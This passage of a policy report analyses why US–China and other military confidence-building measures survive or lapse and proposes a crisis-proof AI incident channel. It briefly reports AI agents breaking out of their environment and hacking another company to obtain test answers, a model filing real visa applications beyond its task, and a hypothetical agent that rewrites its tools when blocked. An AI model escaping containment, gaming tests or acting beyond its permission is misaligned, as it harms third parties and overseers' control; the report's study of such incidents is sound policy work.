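| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, 2019 | American and Chinese experts | Track 2 talks | Pelosi visit, 2022; balloon, 2023 | Persisted | In meetings |
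| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | United States, Soviet Union, then Russia | Code of conduct with yearly reviews | Afghanistan, 1979; airliner, 1983 | Persisted | In use |
| Launch notifications, 1988 | United States, Soviet Union, then Russia | Advance notice | Ukraine war, 2022 | Persisted | In use |
| Cyber measures, 2013 | United States, Russia | Message link and working group | Crimea, 2014 | Link persisted, working group lapsed | In use |
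| India–Pakistan military hotline, 1970s | India, Pakistan | Hotline | Fighting, May 2025 | Persisted | In use |
| India–Pakistan nuclear lists, 1988 | India, Pakistan | Yearly exchange | Fighting, May 2025 | Persisted | Exchange continued; compliance unknown |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, 1998 | United States, China | Regular safety talks | Pelosi visit, 2022 | Lapsed, then revived in 2024 | In meetings |
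| Defense Telephone Link, 2008 | United States, China | Hotline | Balloon, 2023 | Persisted, but China refused the call | On paper |
| New START, 2010 | United States, Russia | Treaty with inspections | Ukraine war, 2022 | Lapsed | On paper, until 2026 |

The four measures still in use all predate the AI efforts. This is weaker evidence against the AI measures than it seems, because an officer can't use a pledge or a summit text to contact anyone, and the incident channel doesn't seem to be working yet. The AI measures have held up well as formal commitments, since no government appears to have publicly renounced a text it had accepted.

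### Six explanations

Governments may keep the promises that require little of them. The Western pledge, the Lima statement and the text of the Political Declaration all fit this explanation, because no signatory is known to have changed its forces to honor them. New START also fits, because it was the most demanding agreement in the table and is the only one that has ended altogether. Vague wording is a separate factor and explains much less. The launch notifications follow precise rules and have lasted since 1988. The Incidents at Sea Agreement also has detailed rules. The official AI talks of 2024 had hardly any agreed content, and they lapsed after one session. Vague wording mainly helps a text survive on paper, because a government can do almost anything without clearly breaking it.

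Two of the conditions that Godek and Elmgren emphasize are a narrow subject and regular meetings. The Incidents at Sea reviews and the UN expert group, which lasted, had both. The first AI talks also fit the pattern, since they had neither and lapsed. Other cases don't fit. Governments stopped the maritime talks and the US–Russian cyber working group despite their narrow subjects. The launch notifications need no meetings, and the REAIM summits have continued with a broad agenda and no fixed schedule.

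A regular format may matter more when governments want to restart talks. At their 2023 summit, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping approved both the maritime group's return and the first AI talks. The maritime group resumed its old format and has kept meeting, while the AI talks were held once and returned only in 2026, under different ministries. This is the closest comparison among these cases, but it is only one pair.

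Support from leaders helps to explain why measures began or were revived, but it explains much less well why they lasted. Summits preceded both rounds of official AI talks and the return of the maritime group, though leaders tend to hold summits when relations are already improving, so some revivals might have happened without their help. Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin personally announced the cyber measures, yet the working group stopped meeting within a year. Officials have kept the launch notifications going with little attention from any president.

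Measures run by working-level professionals have the best record in crises. Naval officers ran the Incidents at Sea reviews, staff at the risk reduction centers handled the missile notices and the 2016 cyber warning, and two generals arranged when India and Pakistan would stop firing. The exceptions are the two military channels between the United States and China, where Chinese officers could not hold a meeting or take a call that their leaders had ruled out. The professionals' apparent advantage may therefore partly reflect how much freedom their governments give them. The AI cases don't help test this, because serving officers don't run any of them.

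Distance from government could explain why the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue lasted, since neither government had much reason to cancel it. It can't explain why some official measures lasted, and the evidence is weak even for unofficial talks. Dialogues that fail tend to leave few traces, so the known examples are mostly ones that survived. One exception is the China–US Track 1.5 dialogue on nuclear weapons, which ended in 2019.

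Decision rules explain who takes part in a measure better than they explain whether it lasts. Deciding by consensus has kept Russia, China, India and the United States in the UN expert group. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), it also made any deal likely to be limited to the little that every country would accept. In the General Assembly, majorities have continued to pass resolutions over Russian and American objections. The Political Declaration and REAIM both let any willing state endorse them, but only the REAIM meetings continued. The United States had organized the declaration's meetings alone, whereas the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain took turns hosting the REAIM summits. Decision rules don't help explain which agreements between two governments lasted, since either government can always refuse.

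Two of the six factors best explain why measures lasted. Promises that required little of governments remain formally in place, but the measures governments have actually used are those run at working level by officers and duty staff, at least outside US–China relations.

### Three causes of failure

These measures can fail for three different reasons, which people often group together as "worse relations." A rival may cut contact as a punishment, a sponsor may lose interest after a change of government, or a member may block a process from within.

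A government that cuts contact usually announces it and gives the reason, as China did after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The United States did the same after Russia annexed Crimea, when it suspended the US-Russia commission that oversaw the cyber working group. Neither China nor the United States has clearly ended an AI measure this way, even when China suspended nuclear talks in July 2024.

This doesn't prove that the AI talks were robust. The two sides had met only once and had not set a date for a second meeting, so Beijing would have gained little leverage by canceling. The new dialogue may be a more useful target. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry placed the September talks within the two countries' economic and trade consultations. If Beijing or Washington broke off those consultations over tariffs, the AI dialogue could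 stop too.

When a sponsor loses interest in a measure, it often announces nothing and has no grievance that the other side could address. The Political Declaration is the clearest example, because the other endorsers had done nothing to offend Washington. The official AI talks are a less clear example, because they had already stalled before Biden left office.

Uncertainty after a leadership change or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) by the political scientist Jane Vaynman. The Trump administration started its own AI dialogue with Beijing 20 months after taking office. That is consistent with Vaynman's argument but hardly tests it, since the dialogue limits no weapons and followed a trade truce.

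When a member blocks a process from within, the meetings can continue without producing a result. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin by the end of 2026, ABC News reported, but the November conference did not authorize them. Outsiders can struggle to establish who blocked a text, because a government that dislikes it can stay quiet if it expects another government's veto. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) names Russia as the blocker, while JURIST attributes the missing treaty mandate to both Russia and the United States.

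The next table gives the likeliest cause for each AI case, including the human-control language that disappeared from the 2026 NPT conference draft.

| AI case | What stopped or weakened | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|
| Western nuclear pledge | Nothing so far | None |
| Lima statement | The two governments have not repeated it jointly | New US administration lost interest |
| Official AI talks | No second session until 2026 | New US administration lost interest, after neglect by both sides |
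| AI incident channel | Not yet working, as far as is known | None of the three; details unfinished |
| Political Declaration | Meetings | New US administration lost interest |
| REAIM summits | American support and the number of endorsers | New US administration lost interest, plus a more demanding text |
| UN expert group | Mandate to negotiate a treaty | Blocked from within |
| NPT conference | Reference to human control | Blocked from within, reportedly by Russia |
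| General Assembly resolutions | American support | New US administration changed its position |
| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | Frequency of meetings | None of the three; sanctions, travel rules and staff changes contributed |

A change of policy in Washington has done more visible damage to the AI measures than a rival breaking off contact in anger, the failure that designers of confidence-building measures usually fear. Such a break may still do more damage, because the official US–China AI talks have never had a regular schedule during a severe downturn in relations. War on the Rocks notes that governments have reached arms control agreements in both tense and calmer periods, so tension alone doesn't predict failure.

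### Why verified limits are rare

None of the AI measures lets a rival verify a limit on weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) offer a general explanation of why governments so often refuse to allow enough inspection. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, so rivals could save a great deal by agreeing to arm less. A government can prove that it is complying by letting the other side inspect, which would address the fear of secret cheating that is commonly assumed to prevent such agreements.

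They found the answer in what else inspectors learn. A team that checks a base for banned weapons may also discover how to attack it. A deal therefore has to meet two requirements:

- Transparency: inspectors must be likely enough to catch cheating that the inspected government won't try it.
- Security: inspectors must not learn so much that their own government would rather attack, or build up its forces, than keep the deal.

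Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Country B promises not to install a certain attack program on its drones, and Country A inspects them. Cheating is worth 30 points to B if it goes undetected and costs B 20 points if A detects it. If p is the probability of detection, B's expected gain from cheating is:

30(1 − p) − 20p = 30 − 50p

Cheating stops paying once p reaches 60 percent. That is the transparency requirement.

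Country A gets 12 points from keeping the deal. Suppose each percentage point of detection also gives A military information worth 0.1 points if A turns on B. At 60 percent detection, this information is worth 6 points, which is less than the 12 points from keeping the deal, so A prefers to keep it and an agreement is possible.

Now suppose B's drone software runs on the same computers as its war plans, and each percentage point of detection gives A information worth 0.3 points. At 60 percent detection, A could gain 18 points by turning against B, which is more than the deal is worth. B can safely allow detection of up to 40 percent, but at that level B would gain 10 points by cheating, so no level of inspection both protects B and deters it from cheating.

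Satellites or spies can sometimes monitor a state well enough that it does not have to admit inspectors. Coe and Vaynman find that most superpower agreements during the Cold War covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the two sides could always find a deal if inspections revealed nothing of military value, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the inspecting state would be no worse off than without an agreement, because it would see the other side's cheating at once and could respond as it would have anyway. The obstacle is that what inspectors learn can be used militarily. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is why Iraq obstructed inspections in the 1990s. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996,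 but Saddam Hussein feared that the United States would use inspections to help overthrow him.

Military AI is a difficult case on this account. Coe and Vaynman expect capabilities that are small, quick to deploy and similar to civilian technology, such as cyber weapons, to require more intrusive inspection than warships. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) add in *Dual Use Deception* that governments want to restrain costly military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology. A closed state with secretive military laboratories also exposes more by admitting inspectors than an open state whose relevant sites belong to civilian companies, which suggests that China would be more reluctant than the United States to admit them.

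Perry World House sees reason for optimism because private companies developed much of the technology, so its testing practices and standards are already partly public. Governments could refer to those in an agreement more easily than to a classified program.

The theory correctly predicts that rivals would have no verified limits on military AI, but this was easy to predict. Cases where governments became reluctant to disclose more are better evidence. Britain, France and the United States kept their promise of human control but opposed a General Assembly text that asked nuclear powers to explain how they carry out such promises. When Putin suspended New START, he complained that the West was demanding to inspect Russian nuclear facilities while helping Ukraine strike Russian strategic air bases.

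Coe and Vaynman's theory helps explain why governments settled for hotlines and declarations. It doesn't explain which confidence-building measures will last, because a government can promise to answer a hotline without admitting inspectors who might find a secret weapons program.

### Why governments wait

Governments usually limit a military technology after at least one of them has it. *Controlling Tomorrow* (Canfil 2019, working paper revised May 2026) emphasizes secrecy as a reason for this delay, which is only partly explained by the difficulty of foreseeing every danger. A leading country conceals its work so that rivals can't copy it. But secrecy also makes it hard for each side to judge the other's progress, and by the time the leader discovers that a rival is catching up, the technology is usually emerging or already in service.

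Suppose American officials believe China is six years behind in software for controlling drone swarms. They reject a ban because they think it would give up a six-year lead. China is actually two years behind but hides this. By the time it demonstrates its own swarm, both armies have units and budgets built around the technology. They might have accepted a ban at the start if they had known how short the American lead would be.

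Canfil therefore expects early limits to appeal only to unusually farsighted governments that have reason to think their lead will be short. The working paper tests the argument using the cases of weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems, along with data on agreements since 1850. Perry World House cites Canfil's 2026 article *The Opacity Trap* for the related point that governments want to stay flexible while they are still adopting a technology.

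For military AI, this predicts declarations and talks now, and binding limits only later, if at all. American policy fits, since the United States prefers voluntary norms on autonomous weapons. Lonergan quotes Trump as saying in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins," and a president who expects to win has little reason to give up the lead. Russia fits less well, because it does not lead in AI but has opposed binding rules more persistently than the United States. It presumably has other reasons, including the usefulness of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

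Secrecy about AI is also uneven, because companies release models that foreigners can test within hours, while armies conceal how they use them. American officials may therefore know fairly well how capable Chinese models are but little about how a Chinese missile brigade uses them.

The two theories predict much the same thing today, so the absence of binding limits can't show which is right. Their predictions would differ if Washington came to believe that it was about to lose its lead. Canfil's theory implies that Washington would then become more interested in limits. Coe and Vaynman would still expect negotiations to fail unless each side could check the other's compliance without learning how to attack it.

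### Limits of the evidence

The table has only 17 cases, and they are not independent. Six of the nine AI measures have the same main shock, the change of administration in Washington in January 2025, so they provide much less evidence about the effects of changes of government than six separate elections would. If Kamala Harris had won in 2024, the Political Declaration plenaries might still be taking place.

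Several explanations can also fit the same measure. The launch notifications are narrow and take little effort, working-level staff handle them, and they need no meetings that a government could cancel. This case alone doesn't show which of those features kept them going. There are more explanations than comparable cases, so one more example could overturn a pattern that fits the existing ones.

The AI measures have had little time to fail. In November 2026 the Lima statement was two years old, while the launch notifications dated back 38 years. The older measures are also a favorable sample, because experts looking for precedents tend to cite agreements that lasted. A fair comparison would include forgotten hotlines and working groups that ended after a year or two.

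Secrecy makes the crisis record unreliable. The public knows from the Pentagon that China refused a call about the balloon, and the Pentagon had reason to publicize the refusal. A duty officer who quietly settled a misunderstanding would have no such reason. But governments might also hide failed calls to avoid embarrassment, so it isn't clear whether the missing cases would make crisis calls look more or less successful.

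The most serious problem may be selection, because governments may sign only commitments they would have kept anyway. If ten countries promise not to let machines launch nuclear weapons and none does, all ten have complied, but the promise may have changed nothing. To show an effect, researchers would need to find a government that wanted to automate a launch decision and held back because of its commitment. There is no such public evidence for the Western pledge or the Lima statement. China's refusal in Seoul suggests only that governments do not always sign automatically.

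### Survival and the risk of war

Even a measure that survived may not have made war less likely. Serious accidents are rare, so a few years without one are weak evidence that a measure works. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a dangerous AI incident between two rivals is 2 percent a year and that a good hotline halves it. The chance of seeing no incident in five years is then about 90 percent without the hotline and 95 percent with it. The difference would be similarly small for any rare event.

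Better evidence would come from data on smaller events, such as how often ships or drones come dangerously close and how quickly each side answers the other's questions. Fewer close encounters would not by themselves show that a measure worked, because better relations can also reduce them, as may have happened at sea during détente.

A surviving measure could also increase risk. A commander who expects the hotline to resolve any misunderstanding may send an autonomous ship closer to a rival's coast, and then find that nobody answers. No public evidence shows that this has happened with an AI measure, but the possibility is a reason to worry when two governments praise a channel every year without ever testing it.

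A measure that lapsed may still have been useful while it lasted. American and Russian inspectors visited each other's nuclear bases for about nine years under New START, and both governments kept what they learned after the visits stopped. That knowledge has become less useful as the forces have changed, but it probably made some worst-case guesses less likely in the meantime.

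## How to design an AI safety agreement that can outlast a crisis

American and Chinese officials agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they have published no rules for using it. Researchers have proposed several designs that could fill the gap. Most would limit the harm once a crisis has started rather than prevent an AI accident. Brookings calls this preparedness, as distinct from governance, which makes a crisis less likely.

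### The main proposals

Godek and Elmgren, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, propose a standing AI Risk and Incident Dialogue between the United States and China. Officials would use it to:

- develop shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents;
- exchange routine information about risks, incidents and each country's own rules;
- set procedures for notifying each other of an incident;
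- consult after an incident and review what happened.

Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group, as in the Strategic and Economic Dialogue of the Obama years. Its subgroups would bring together technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry, on both military and civilian subjects. The two governments would introduce all this in phases. Definitions are the natural place to start, since officials can't report an incident they haven't defined, and joint reviews require the most from both sides.

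Godek and Elmgren propose adapting the existing maritime safety talks, defense policy talks and Defense Telephone Link to cover military AI in the physical world, such as armed drone boats. This would save years of negotiation. But China canceled or ignored all three in 2022 and 2023, so this part of the plan would depend on channels that have already failed in a crisis.

An earlier, narrower design avoids that weakness. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh propose housing the channel in civilian agencies, because political quarrels tend to disrupt military contacts first. The State Department would lead for the United States, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests companies' models for the government. China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main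 AI regulator.

Choosing the hosts could take time. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies with some role in governing advanced AI, none clearly in charge of such talks, and describes a similar problem in China.

Kelly and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. Elmgren and Koh similarly suggest that officials keep the channel working through regular exchanges when nothing is wrong. Operators on the Washington–Moscow hotline have long sent each other test messages every hour. A similar routine for AI would let staff practice and give early warning of trouble. If Beijing stopped answering the tests after an arms sale to Taiwan, Washington would know before an emergency that the channel was down.

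The other main design deals with machines that meet at sea or in the air. Horowitz and Scharre's 2021 CNAS paper suggested an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modeled partly on the US–Soviet naval agreement of 1972. States would share information about autonomous systems they planned to deploy in disputed areas, and their militaries would consult about complaints, perhaps with a hotline for incidents in progress. Rules of the road would govern how the machines behaved. The two sides could check compliance with these rules far more easily than with a limit on software, because a foreign navy can see whether a drone boat keeps its distance but can't read its code.

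Horowitz and Scharre prefer rules that hurt whoever breaks them. An army that refuses to take prisoners, for example, gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death. The equivalent for autonomous ships might be a declared policy of firing only when fired upon. If every navy adopted it, none would gain by shooting first. As a warning, they cite the First World War, when the old rules for stopping merchant ships required submarines to surface, which exposed them to attack. The rules collapsed and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. A rule that drones must broadcast their position would probably collapse in wartime too, so it suits tense peacetime encounters better than combat.

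It would also do little about an AI agent inside a computer network, which has no outward behavior for a foreign officer to watch.

### A worked example

Suppose a maintenance network for an American early-warning radar begins to fail. The network doesn't carry missile tracks, but technicians need it to keep the radar running. The cause is a program that guesses passwords, rewrites its tools when blocked, and never seems to wait for instructions. It runs on rented servers in Singapore and appears to use a Chinese company's AI model that anyone can download. It could belong to the Chinese military, to criminals, or to a company that has lost control of a test.

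The last possibility is realistic. LawAI, a research institute, describes a 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents, apparently without being told to, broke out to the internet through an unknown software flaw and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to get the answers to a set of test problems they had been given.

The times and deadlines below are invented. Technicians notice the fault at 3:10 a.m. and recognize an AI agent by 4:00. Whether they should tell Beijing depends on a threshold the two governments would have had to agree on beforehand. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This definition sensibly excludes software that gets gradually worse, but it might also exclude a half-working maintenance network. Networks connected to nuclear warning or command need a lower threshold, such as one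 met by any suspected autonomous agent inside them, even if it has done no damage. The governments would have to describe these networks by type, because listing them individually would give the other side a list of targets.

Bad relations could stop the process here. Elmgren and Koh propose keeping clearly hostile acts by a state out of the channel, and analysts who already expect a Chinese attack will be quicker to decide they are seeing one. The agreement should therefore treat an agent of unknown origin as an incident until there is good evidence of who sent it.

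At 4:15 the duty officer concludes that the intrusion meets the threshold. The agreement allows one hour for a first message and names the office in Beijing that will receive it. It lists contacts by post rather than by name, so the list still works after an election or a purge. The Defense Telephone Link would be too slow, since Elmgren and Koh report that setting up a call requires 48 hours' notice. The greater danger is in Washington, where the White House may have ordered during a tariff war that nothing go to Beijing without its approval. On a Friday morning, that approval could take until midday. The duty officer needs standing permission to send the first message, which the White House is more likely to grant if the contents are fixed in advance.

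At 5:00 the officer sends a standard form listing the time of the event, the type of network, what the program is doing, the addresses it is using and the sender's confidence about its origin ("unknown"). The officer also uses the form to ask whether China recognizes the program and to promise an update in three hours. The form leaves out how the Americans found the program and whether the radar still works. If both sides have a numbered category for "autonomous program, origin unknown", their duty officers don't need to settle during the incident whether "super intelligence" and "AI" mean the same thing.

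The Chinese office has 30 minutes to acknowledge the message, which it should be able to do without approval from above. Within six hours, it must give one of three answers: the program is ours and we are stopping it, it is not ours, or we don't know yet. "We don't know yet" has to be an acceptable answer, or a nervous official won't reply.

In a severe downturn, a message may get no reply. The two governments should agree beforehand that silence is not an admission of guilt, and American commanders should plan on getting no reply. The message would still be worth sending because, if Chinese intelligence sees American radar crews and bomber bases suddenly become busier, officials in Beijing will have an explanation other than preparations for a first strike. The US–Russian launch notices also need no reply.

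By noon the technicians have removed the program. The agreement calls for a written account from each side within 30 days, followed by a meeting of engineers. Suppose the engineers find that a start-up in a third country had lost control of the agent during a test. They could then trace how the agent reached the radar's contractor and, if the threshold had caused delay, adjust it. Beijing might cancel the meeting if relations were bad, so the written accounts should be due whether or not the engineers meet. The agreement could also state that an alleged violation is a reason to hold the review. The US–Soviet naval meeting in 1980 went ahead because of that argument.

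### Objections to incident notification

A warning may reveal too much to a rival. Had the agents in the OpenAI case broken into a Chinese company, an honest American message might have disclosed that an unreleased model could find and exploit unknown software flaws. In the radar example, the message reveals to China that someone has reached a network near an American warning system. A fixed form reduces this risk, since the recipient can block a program's known addresses without learning how it got in. But sometimes the victim needs to know about the flaw to close it, and intelligence agencies might want to keep it secret for their own use. Governments will probably share less than the other side needs to protect itself, but a message with few details could still keep the recipient from mistaking an accident for an attack.

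A government might also lie. It could call a deliberate intrusion an accident to gain a few hours, or send false alarms to learn how the other side responds. An agreement can limit the damage by stating that a message doesn't oblige the recipient to relax its defenses. Technical claims are easier to check than political ones. If Beijing says it has shut down certain servers, American engineers can see whether traffic from them stops. Years of minor exchanges would also give each side a record against which to judge the next message.

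Kimmel, a former American diplomat, gives a better reason for pessimism. Kimmel writes that Xi Jinping's 2015 promise not to support commercial cyber theft was short-lived and unenforceable, partly because it depended on what a government had "intended" and neither side trusted the other to judge that. An incident form should therefore cover events and leave out motives.

Elmgren and Koh deal with the difficulty of attribution in a similar way, by keeping it out of the channel. Officials can say that a program is spreading and how to slow it without knowing who wrote it. This works well for an accident, but less well when the victim's leaders have to decide within the hour whether to retaliate, because what they then most want to know is who did it. The channel might give them more time, but only if they are willing to wait.

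Companies hold much of the evidence, and they may not know about an incident for weeks. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice form found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The company disclosed this in October. The White House then said that developers must report incidents immediately, and it put a senior Pentagon official in charge of designing a reporting process.

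Existing reporting deadlines are too slow for an emergency. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, New York law gives companies about 72 hours to report an incident, California requires reports of critical safety incidents, and Chinese rules call for rapid reporting of serious ones. In the radar example, Beijing's answer was due in six hours. A Chinese official could not give a useful answer in that time if the model's developer had three days to reply to its own government.

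IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026) describes Senator Maria Cantwell's plan to combine a crisis line to Beijing with mandatory safety standards and independent audits in the United States. Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends involving the leading developers in the talks while keeping the developers' own interests in mind. A company has an interest in avoiding blame, so it should not be the only judge of whether its accident was serious. Elmgren and Koh accept that domestic reporting is still underdeveloped in both countries but would start negotiating the channel anyway because that will take time.

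The objection best supported by history is that Beijing may withhold communication as punishment or demand something in return for it. According to Elmgren and Koh, calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and again after the 2001 collision off Hainan. Their main reply is that neither side will use communication as leverage if both fear the same accidents about equally. They see signs of such fear in China, where the 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

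Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, would separate the safety talks from economic bargaining altogether. This would remove one source of leverage, but the talks would also lose the trade officials who revived them. And the shared danger of a collision did not keep the maritime safety talks going in 2022.

A well-designed agreement can reduce what a government gains by refusing to communicate, though it can't force the government to answer. It can have low-level staff handle communication, using written messages and procedures that don't require a meeting. Such a channel would attract less attention, so suspending it would be a weaker form of protest.

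### Limits on training and deployment

Some proposals go beyond warnings. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that American officials discuss the pace of advanced AI development with China. An agreement might forbid companies to put certain models into military service, or to train models above a certain size until they had passed safety tests. Experience with hotlines and declarations is only partly useful for designing such an agreement.

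The practical lessons apply fairly well to a binding agreement, which also needs shared definitions, a contact office that responds, staff who stay when a president leaves, and review meetings that continue during disputes. But a binding agreement can't be expected to survive as well as the declarations did, because they asked little of governments, while a limit on training would cost companies revenue and might cause a country to lose its lead. Horowitz and Scharre think democracies are especially vulnerable if the other side cheats, because their bureaucracies tend to comply with what their governments sign.

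Verification is also much harder for AI than it was for missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, although a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart with a device that measured neutrons from the warheads. There is no such instrument for an AI model. Researchers can examine a model's inner workings, but their methods don't yet give answers that all experts would accept.

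Limits on training are somewhat easier to check than limits on use, because training a large model takes a great many chips. Here is a rough example with invented figures. A data center has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice they run at 40 percent of capacity. Together they perform:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

If the treaty limits a single model to 10²⁷ operations, the center would need 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days, to reach that limit. Inspectors who count the chips and visit twice a year can therefore be sure that nobody there has broken the limit between visits, but someone could still have broken it over a whole year or by linking several centers. To rule out both, inspectors would have to learn what the chips had been doing, which might also reveal how the other country builds its models or plans its wars.

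Limits on deployment are even harder to verify, because an army could copy a forbidden model in minutes and run it on ordinary military servers. Governments could perhaps monitor how systems behave, as in the proposed autonomous incidents agreement, but an update on the first day of a war can change a system that behaved well in peacetime.

A treaty would also face political obstacles, since it would need the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate. President Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Kimmel doubts that China would accept limits either, since it may see them as a covert way to contain it. Kimmel compares this to China's refusal to negotiate over nuclear weapons while it has fewer of them.

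### Whether small measures lead to larger ones

Many supporters of modest talks see them as a first step. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes limiting the current dialogue to exchanging technical practices, without negotiations. Red lines and limits on releasing models would wait until the two sides have gradually built confidence. Kimmel also expects that sharing information could provide a foundation for more ambitious arrangements.

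Kimmel's survey helps explain the caution. Seven former American officials who had negotiated with China and six people from unofficial talks or AI safety work rated 12 possible topics for cooperation. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials rated only two topics above 50 percent for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. The survey can't show which group is right, because it had only 13 participants, mostly from Kimmel's own contacts.

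Europe offers the best case for gradual progress. In 1975 governments agreed at Helsinki to announce large military exercises. In 1986 they agreed in Stockholm to admit inspectors to check them, and in 1990 NATO and the Warsaw Pact accepted limits on tanks and artillery, with much more intrusive inspections. Each later agreement used habits and definitions from the one before. But Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and wanted to cut Soviet military spending, so announcing exercises may have made the later agreements easier to write without being the reason anyone signed them.

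The opposite view is that a small agreement can reduce the pressure for a larger one. The nuclear test ban of 1963 is a good example, although it was a treaty rather than a confidence-building measure. The United States and the Soviet Union discussed ending all tests but could not agree on how many inspections to allow. They banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, which were easier to detect, and moved their testing underground. Radioactive fallout declined, public concern faded, and each country went on to conduct more tests than it had before the treaty. Governments did not complete a full ban until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

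Something similar could happen with AI. Horowitz and Scharre warned that a vague code of conduct might weaken the momentum for broader cooperation. Kimmel adds that governments may want talks that achieve nothing, because the meetings make them look responsible or help them delay binding rules. An American or Chinese leader asked about limits on dangerous models could point to the incident channel as proof that the problem is being dealt with.

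The two views are easier to reconcile if small measures are judged by what they leave for later inspectors. A sentence in a summit readout leaves nothing they could use. An incident agreement could require companies to keep records, give both governments the same definitions and let engineers compare evidence after an accident. These provisions would supply some of what a limit on AI training needs, even if the agreement's negotiators had no such limit in mind. They would not settle how much each side could inspect, the dispute over which negotiators gave up on a full nuclear test ban in 1963.
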